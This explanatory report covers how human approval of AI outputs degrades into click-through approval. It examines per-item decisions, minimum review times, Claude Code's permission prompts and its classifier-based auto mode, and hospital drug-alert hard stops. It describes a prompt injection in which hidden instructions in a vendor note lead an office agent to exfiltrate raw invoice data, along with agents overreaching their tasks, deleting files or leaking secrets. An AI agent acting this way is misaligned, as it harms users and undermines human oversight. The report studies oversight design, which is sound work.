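# Item-by-item decisions and minimum review times as controls against click-through approval of AI outputs

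## What click-through approval is, and three controls against it

Click-through approval means approving an item without examining it enough to notice that it is wrong. It arises where a person must approve each of an AI system's outputs before it takes effect, such as an email an assistant has drafted or a command a coding agent has proposed. If approving becomes a reflex, the mistakes the person was meant to catch go through anyway, and that person is recorded as having approved them. An organisation can counter this by requiring reviewers to record a decision on every item, setting a minimum time for each review, and tracking how thoroughly people review as the volume of output grows.

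*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical approval screen for an AI agent, a system that carries out actions as well as writing text. The screen shows a plain summary of what the agent is about to do, such as emailing a report to a named address. A colour marks how hard the action would be to undo, with red for irreversible. The reviewer can click Approve, Reject or Modify, and can open a panel to see the agent's reasons.

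Suppose two reviewers get such a request on the same morning. One opens the report, checks that it is the right version and that the address belongs to the right client, and presses Approve. The other has approved thirty of these since breakfast and presses Approve without checking. Both decisions happen to be correct, and both leave the same record, a name and a timestamp next to the word "approved". *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends logging both when the system notified the reviewer and when the reviewer responded. The gap between those times doesn't reliably distinguish the two reviewers, because a request that sat unread for ten minutes and then got a one-second click shows the same gap as one that was read for ten minutes.

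### Why attention fades

Conscientious people also click through approvals. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a rating suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too.

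Rare errors are also harder to notice. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites visual-search research in which people disproportionately missed rare targets, and concludes that the burden of checking can grow as a model becomes more accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) connects the problem to situation awareness, a person's ongoing understanding of what is happening. People who rarely have to intervene lose that understanding, so they lack it when intervention matters.

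An experiment with a coding agent gives weak evidence that people check more carefully after seeing an error, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained an error that made an automatic check fail in another two. In the other two it contained a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants caught the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The evidence is weak because those 11 tasks came from only six people, and because the catch rate over the whole session was about the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

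Another factor is habituation, the weakening of people's response to a prompt that keeps appearing. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system whose software showed 53,106 interruptive alerts a month to staff treating inpatients. These alerts took up roughly 71 hours of staff time a month, or just under five seconds each. In earlier research, clinicians ignored up to 96% of alerts.

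Software developers face the same problem with agents that keep asking for permission, which *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) calls approval fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn toolmakers against treating a run of approvals as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue.

Closer attention does not always help. Among 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a reviewer who carefully reads "python3 setup.py" still does not know what the script contains.

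### The three controls

A forced-disposition point is a step at which work cannot proceed until a person has recorded a disposition for each item, meaning a decision to accept, edit, reject, or escalate it to someone else. This control targets batch approval, where a reviewer with forty drafts can click "approve all" without opening any of them. Removing that button forces a separate decision on each draft, but the reviewer can still click Accept forty times in less than a minute without reading them.

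A review-time floor prevents hasty approvals by setting the shortest time that must pass before the system accepts or counts an approval of one item. A designer can keep the Approve button grey for thirty seconds, or accept an earlier click but not count it as an approval. A workload cap, which limits how many items one person may review in a shift, controls only the average time per item, so a reviewer can still spend ten minutes on one item and two seconds on the next. The floor rules out the two-second approval, but it cannot make the reviewer read the item during the wait.

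Neither item-by-item decisions nor minimum review times do much for a team that has too much to review, and minimum times may lengthen the queue. Overload has to be measured by tracking review depth against production volume. Review depth is how thoroughly someone examined an item, which an organisation has to infer from traces such as comments, edits, sources opened, and planted errors caught (known errors put into the queue on purpose). Production volume is the number or size of the outputs that need review in a period. If volume doubles and comments per item halve, reviewers are probably keeping up by examining each item less thoroughly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists such indicators, including the median review time compared with the time available for the decision, the length of the queue, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Tracking doesn't block any approvals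 by itself, so someone has to check the figures and then add reviewers or send less into the queue.

"Forced-disposition point" and "review-time floor" are descriptive labels, not established terms. Agent builders call the first an approval gate, and designers of oversight screens call the second a minimum dwell time. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* distinguishes three kinds of alert in hospital software: passive alerts, which prescribers can pass without responding; soft stops, which they can close without making a decision; and hard stops, which they must respond to before continuing. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* defines a hard stop more strictly, as one that users can get past, if at all, only by taking some significant action, such as consulting a pharmacist. Under the looser definition, a compulsory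 yes/no box is a hard stop, even though people can click through it as easily as any other prompt.

### More to review than there is time for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Naito points out that rules like this one presuppose reviewers with the capacity to scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is, and puts the presupposition into symbols. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that one output needs at the depth the institution requires, and C the reviewer time available. Substantive review is possible only if

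V × L ≤ C.

Take 400 AI-drafted letters a week that need six minutes each, or 40 hours in all. If the reviewers have only 20 hours, then either half the letters go unread or the average letter gets three minutes. Both ways the detection rate d falls, d being the share of wrong items that reviewers catch. With an error rate p, the number of errors that get through is

V × p × (1 − d).

Suppose 2% of the letters, or eight a week, are wrong. At illustrative detection rates, reviewers with enough time catch 80% of them and miss an average of 1.6 a week, while reviewers short of time catch 30% and miss 5.6. Three and a half times as many wrong letters then go out, even though the AI system is no worse and the procedure hasn't changed.

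Reported errors follow a different formula, V × p × d, and in the example they fall from 6.4 to 2.4. A manager who judges the AI system by these reports will conclude that it has improved. Naito also argues that overloaded reviewers keep approving submissions and reporting their throughput, partly by clearing submissions in batches, and that the institution seems to function when seen from outside.

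Better models may not solve the problem. If AI assistance triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, hiring enough reviewers to double the hours available postpones the overload by only 2.6 years.

Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, supported by one line of evidence from patent examination on what happens when time per item shrinks. The argument about growth concerns institutions that anyone can submit to, such as patent offices and journals, whereas a company that runs its own drafting system can reduce how much it drafts. The inequality is also nearly true by definition, because L already includes "the depth the institution requires". An organisation needs to know how steeply d falls as the minutes per item shrink, and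 it can find that out only by measuring.

### Decisions recorded, time spent, errors caught

An organisation can collect evidence that somebody recorded a decision, that reviewers spent time on the review, or that they caught errors. These are easy to confuse, and the first takes by far the least effort to collect.

Click-through approval is also the least useful kind of review. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

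Counting rejections helps a little. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* puts it, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, whatever the process document says. But a plausible rejection rate is weak evidence of careful review. A reviewer who rejected eight of the 400 letters at random would match the expected 2% rate but catch, on average, only 0.16 of the eight wrong ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar point about high correction rates and recommends reading such figures together with a close review of individual cases. High agreement rates are just as hard to interpret. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that Spanish police followed Viogén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure means little unless we also know how often the system was right and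 whether officers departed from it when it was wrong.

Time is better evidence, though still indirect. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect, so the gap probably overstates how much longer they spent reviewing. People who suspect a defect also spend longer on a task, but forcing people to spend longer doesn't necessarily make them suspect one. Keyboard activity may be a misleading measure of how closely people review. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they caught the defect, compared with about 43% where they missed it.

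Reviewers' own assessments can't settle whether a review was effective either. Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect).

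Only the share of errors that reviewers catch shows that oversight worked. That share is hard to calculate for an ordinary queue, because the organisation knows how many errors reviewers found but not how many they missed. The experimenters knew the total because they had planted the defects themselves. An organisation can also plant errors, or it can wait for complaints to reveal the ones reviewers missed.

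## Permission prompts in a coding agent: approval at every step

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits the project's files and runs commands on the developer's computer. Until August 2026 it started by default in manual mode, which puts a forced-disposition point before nearly every step that can change something. According to *permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, the agent in this mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, and continues only once the user has answered.

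The user sees the proposed command or edit and can approve it, refuse it, or approve it with "don't ask again", which grants standing permission. In later versions, prompts for shell commands also include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and leaves most later ones to an automated check. A user who is tired of deciding item by item can therefore stop doing so from within the prompt.

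### How users answer the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. These rates aren't proof of carelessness, since most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Users' settings are more informative, because the 97% covers only the prompts that users had not already switched off. An allow-rule lets commands of a certain type run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic gives 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow any command to an interpreter such as Python. The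 second kind is hardly narrower, since a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that bypasses the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests. 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (the answers overlap). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who reads the requests called it exhausting. Another said prompts defeat the point of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another described giving up on reading anything when a delivery was due in three hours. However, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

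Developers who carefully review an agent's finished code don't seem to review its actions much more closely than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve some actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who knew of none). Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and see more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

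### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how many dangerous commands people let through, which approval rates and self-reports can't show. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, for what they knew as a coding study, and had them work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm. Anthropic also tested the same commands on the classifier behind auto mode, a second AI model that decides whether to block an action.

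The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, and the remaining cells of the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

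The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Adding the testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, assuming they behaved the same way when they saw fewer prompts.

The share of dangerous commands the testers caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main problem, because even early in a session the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

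These results warrant caution. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it makes the product and published the experiment in the article announcing the new default. The testers were not working in their own codebases and had nothing to lose by approving, so they were probably less careful than someone whose files are at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so a real user facing a subtler command might do no better.

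The decline over a session is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points rather than following the same people as they tire. Anthropic says the swap came "partway through each session", but doesn't say whether it randomised the position. If the position wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

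Anthropic also doesn't compare how often the testers and the classifier refused harmless commands. Testers who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have had the same 13.6% catch rate, without recognizing any danger. A classifier that blocked every command would score 100% and be useless. The missing comparison matters more for the classifier's score than for the testers', because 910 of 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command, however they handled harmless ones.

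The experiment had no minimum review time, so we can't tell from it whether an enforced wait of a few seconds, which researchers have tried on other dialogs, would have raised the 13.6%.

### Prompts that show more of the evidence

Some of the testers may have read the command and failed to see the danger, and better information might help such people. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with office tasks in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent built the file can see the breach.

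Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were malicious and broke the user's instructions.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
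| The same, plus the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The facts in the log, organised around a statement of the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first interface to the last, and most of the fall came from adding facts. The consequence statement gave the same facts as the log in a different arrangement. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that this change cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but their interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the arrangement may have made no difference. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence statement.

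The Approve button was never locked, but volunteers still took about twice as long with the fullest interface as with the short description because they had more to read. Slower decisions weren't always better. People shown the consequence statement decided faster than people shown the log and approved fewer unsafe requests.

A coding agent would be a harder setting. Anthropic writes that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Reviewing a hundred would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 with the consequence statement. The volunteers faced only 12 requests, half of them malicious, so they had little time to get bored and plenty of reason to stay suspicious. Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister the analysis, and only 20 people used each interface. Their study supports giving better evidence to reviewers who are already paying attention, but it wasn't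 designed to test whether this would help after the fiftieth prompt.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Another option is to ask people for fewer, more consequential decisions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent researches a task and writes a plan, and in most sessions it can't edit the project's code until the user approves. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more.

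Users may well look harder at plans than at permission prompts, but the two rejection rates would differ even if they didn't, because a plan bundles many choices. If users objected to each choice 3% of the time, as they do with prompts, they would reject a plan containing 16 independent choices about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39).

Rejecting a plan is also milder than refusing a command, because the user selects "No, keep planning" and then tells the agent what to change. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more developers had intervened to correct the agent's work than to stop a dangerous command. Sixty-five percent had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% because its approach was wrong or overcomplicated, and 51% because it changed more than they had requested, compared with 34% who had intervened over a risky or destructive command.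 A plan is a good place to notice the first three problems, but it may not include a dangerous command, because the agent chooses many commands as it works.

The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones. Anthropic reports no experiment with a planted error in a plan. Whether people catch dangerous plans matters more now that the first option on the plan screen approves the plan and starts auto mode, because that approval can be the user's last decision before the agent finishes. Users can also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab, which normally switches between modes, approves the plan when pressed on that screen.

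One study directly tested whether fewer prompts get closer attention, and its results aren't encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions served the user's requests and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on all 18 and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and left ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. This group blocked 53.9%. The gap is small for groups of 34 and 44 people, but it isn't an improvement. The second group spent about 12 seconds per prompt, against 8 in the first, although their ten prompts were also the harder ones.

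"Overreach" in this experiment means going beyond the assigned task, which is sometimes welcome. Most participants in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and may have wanted it. The experiment may also have failed to show a difference in fatigue because 10 prompts were already too many or 18 were still too few.

A third group in Yan's experiment made even larger decisions. Before the day began, they set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of overreach, the lowest share of the three. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully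 randomised.

Unlike Yan's participants, Claude Code users who write rules mostly allow whole classes of commands. A likely reason is that they write the rules after weeks of permission prompts, while Yan's participants had not yet seen one. If so, neither group was really deciding in advance what an agent should be allowed to do.

### Auto mode: a classifier in place of most prompts

Anthropic responded by no longer asking people to make most of these decisions. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans started in auto mode by default, and the documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

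According to Anthropic, auto mode allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review those afterwards through version control. Most other actions go to the classifier. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to manual approvals. Auto mode also disables the broadest allow-rules, which would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

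Adding the second pass reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's early tests, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. With the second pass, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but misses rose to 17%. The set contained only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on a set of synthetic misbehaviour that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used to attack it.

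Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the tester experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

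Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue against relying on such a classifier. They accept that approval prompts turn users into "OK-button machines", but they argue that whether an action is acceptable depends on what the user wants. In their view, a request like "fix this bug" leaves much of that unsaid, and no model can recover information the user never gave. They add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model that checks it.

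Anthropic's account of the classifier's misses supports the first argument. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had written "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's existing history. None of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. However, such attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with no classifier, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

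Wang and colleagues also cite industry practice. In April 2026 they counted 21 agent products, including Claude Code, and found none that relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Anthropic's change of default has weakened that argument. The argument about intent still holds, but it favours human approval only if people consider what they intend before clicking. In the tester experiment, few people seem to have done so.

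Anthropic wrote in its earlier post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action carefully. But people are poor judges of whether they review carefully. Nearly half of the practitioners in the Salerno survey said they read requests carefully, and in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who missed a defect were confident in their code.

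Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on) themselves. A team can enforce this with an "ask" rule, which forces a prompt even in auto mode. If it writes such rules only for, say, deployments and database changes, its developers will see a few important prompts instead of hundreds of mostly unimportant ones. That is a sensible use of a forced-disposition point, but reducing the number of prompts won't be enough. Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts than with 18, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. The remaining prompts would also need to show what the command will do, as the better interfaces in the Hossain study did.

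For changes to files, a tool can postpone the decision until the effects are visible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, so the user reviews the actual changes instead of guessing what a command will do. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents inspected the staged changes and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three. Staging doesn't help with leaked secrets, because a later review can't take back a password that an agent has already sent to a stranger. Secrets leaked in 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the same study.

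## Drug-order alerts that will not let the clinician proceed

When a clinician orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and shows an alert for problems such as an allergy or a dangerous combination with another drug. Clinicians often dismiss these alerts, much as developers approve most of a coding agent's permission prompts. Some hospitals have therefore tried alerts that clinicians can't dismiss, and researchers have measured how these affected prescribing and, less often, patients.

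### What the clinician has to do

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a Boston hospital group whose drug-interaction alerts vary with the severity of the interaction. For a less serious interaction, the software shows a notice and the prescriber can carry on without responding. If the interaction is likely to cause serious injury, the software interrupts the order, and the prescriber must either cancel the order or override the alert. To override it, the prescriber chooses a reason from a list, such as "Will monitor as recommended" or "No reasonable alternatives". Anyone who chooses "Other" is supposed to type an explanation. If the interaction is life-threatening, the prescriber can't override the alert and must discontinue the interacting drug before continuing.

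Only the alert for life-threatening risks is a hard stop. The alert that requires a reason is also a forced-disposition point, but a prescriber can get past it in a few clicks without changing the order. Between 2009 and 2011, prescribers overrode 60% of the 24,849 alerts their practices received, although the hospital group had already tuned the system to reduce false alarms. Slight and colleagues examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 158 of them (32%) inappropriate.

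Other hospitals have had worse results. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) covers more than 16,000 interaction alerts, of which clinicians overrode nearly 96%. They overrode 87% of the high-priority alerts, and reviewers who read the patients' charts considered only 0.5% of those overrides appropriate. About five adverse drug events occurred for every 100 overrides. Figures like these are the main argument for removing the option to dismiss.

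### The warfarin trial

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a near hard stop in a randomised trial published in 2010. The alert concerned the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom described the pair as "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

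The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, to two groups at two Philadelphia hospitals. Clinicians in the first group who ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together, saw a pop-up stating that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get around it only by entering on the order that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or by bypassing the computer and phoning a pharmacist. Strom's team deliberately made the bypass inconvenient. For the second group, the hospitals followed their usual practice of having a pharmacist phone the prescriber about the combination.

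The researchers counted a response to an alert as desired if the clinician did not reorder the triggering drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the usual-practice group (13.5%). This is a large effect, but the ten-minute limit may have exaggerated it, because if a pharmacist phoned half an hour later and persuaded the doctor to change the order, that change would not have counted for the usual-practice group.

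The trial was to last seven months, but the university's ethics board ended it after six because four patients in the hard-stop group had received treatment late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm, but Strom told HealthExec that the intervention had caused harm.

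The board had originally objected to the trial because it was so confident in the alert that it thought leaving half the clinicians without it was unethical. It agreed to the trial only if someone monitored patients for harm. Without that monitoring, the hospitals might have seen a fourfold improvement and kept the alert.

The measure of success couldn't have revealed the problem, because it counted a desired response whenever a doctor didn't reorder the drug, whether the order was dangerous or necessary. At the usual-practice rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the block accounts for roughly 85 more. That is one delayed treatment for every 21 extra orders dropped. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled, which a count of orders doesn't measure.

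The on-screen exception may have been too narrow. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, but the pop-up accepted only one reason, and clinicians with a different one had to phone. Some of the damage was also accidental. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) quotes a description of the trial that mentions "inadvertent warfarin discontinuation".

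### Reviews of many alerts

A team at Yale University reviewed 32 articles on hard stops and found that most reported improvements. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, which let the user continue after entering a reason. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that the hard stop did better in three of them and that the fourth found no difference. None of the four compared rates of adverse events under the two designs, so they did not resolve the safety concern that ended Strom's trial.

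Bell and colleagues' more recent review covers 69 studies of prescribing alerts, 58 of which reported better prescribing. Randomised trials found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than studies with weaker designs, which compared prescribing before and after an alert or followed it over time (50 of 56). Only 12 of those 56 studies clearly allowed for seasonal changes, and only 29 clearly compared similar groups.

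The review also can't show whether blocking is necessary. Its category of interruptive alerts includes any alert that requires a response, so it mixes hard stops with alerts a clinician can override. All four studies of alerts that required no response also reported better prescribing, but that is a small number of studies and none was randomised.

### Ways around the block

People who can't dismiss a prompt may avoid the screen where it appears. In one study in the Yale review, a hard stop required clinicians to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. Recording did not increase, and users said they avoided the template because of the hard stop. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were typing false values to stay below the alert's threshold. In a third, clinicians had to complete a pain assessment, and many took the fastest route through it even when this left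 inaccurate or contradictory notes in the patient's record.

False entries are arguably worse than missing ones, because an invented pain score looks like a measurement, while a blank field shows the next doctor that nobody has recorded the patient's pain. Similarly, if a reviewer must tick "checked against source" before sending an AI-drafted letter, a manager may later treat the tick as proof that someone made the comparison.

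*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes clinicians who entered dummy data in compulsory fields and shared login details to avoid delays. It also reports that several emergency departments required a pharmacist to authorise certain drugs, which delayed urgent treatment and led to adverse outcomes. The hospitals then let staff override the rule in an emergency and kept the pharmacist's review for cases that could wait.

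### What people enter when they must give a reason

A softer alternative to a block is to let clinicians continue if they give a reason. In theory this makes them think, and it leaves a record that someone can check. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined such a rule at two Saudi Arabian hospitals over two and a half years. Doctors overrode 95% of alerts, 4.2 million in all, and had to choose a reason from a menu each time.

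Doctors chose "No Overridden Reason Selected", a menu option, for 38% of the overrides. For another 43% they chose "Physician Approved Override", which means only that the physician approved the override. So about four in five selections gave no information about the patient or the drug. Doctors could also type a reason, but 68% of the 13,461 typed entries were nonsense, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

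Most of the decisions behind these entries seem to have been reasonable. Clinical pharmacists checked a sample of 307 overrides and judged 244 (79%) appropriate. Duplicate-drug warnings made up 80% of all alerts, and a doctor could trigger several of them by combining tablets of different strengths into a single dose of warfarin. A doctor who gets the same irrelevant warning several times during one prescription has nothing useful to write, so an empty reason in this system was poor evidence of a bad decision.

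Prescribers in the Boston study chose "Other" and typed nothing in 80 of the 496 overrides. The study also found a possible justification in the patient's notes in 70 of those 80 cases, often that the patient had taken both drugs before.

Specific override reasons were also unreliable. Slight and colleagues compared some of these reasons with what the prescriber did next, using only overrides they had already judged appropriate.

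| Reason the prescriber chose | What the researchers looked for | Cases where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | A test ordered within the recommended period | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | The dose adjusted, or suitable monitoring where the alert gave no dose | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | Enough time on the newer drug for it to build up in the body | 63 of 78 (81%) |

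The reason about the patient's past was accurate more often than the two in which prescribers promised to act, but its test was also easier to pass, because it checked only that the patient had been on the drug long enough, not that they had tolerated it. The sample consisted of the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so others may keep their promises more reliably. Still, "will monitor" was the most common reason both in this study and in the hospital described in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, where it accounted for a third of overrides. If two thirds of such promises go unkept, a hospital that counts them as monitoring will badly overestimate how many patients it is monitoring.

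The menus of override reasons are partly to blame. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected 177 different override reasons from 10 American sites. One site offered three and another 100, and many sites listed reasons unrelated to drug interactions. A busy prescriber given 100 options will probably pick one near the top.

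Better-designed menus can produce more plausible answers. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors overrode more than half of these alerts, most often giving as their reason that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. The study interprets these answers as a sign that the doctors had read and understood the recommendation. That may be right, but the answers are also promises, similar to the one that the Boston prescribers mostly failed to keep.

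These results are evidence against requiring reviewers to give a reason for every AI output they approve. Most outputs are presumably fine, so reviewers would have little to write about them. They would soon settle on "Reviewed, OK", which adds no more to the record than "Physician Approved Override" did. In the earlier example of 400 letters a week, spending ten seconds on each reason would take more than an hour of the overstretched reviewers' 20 hours.

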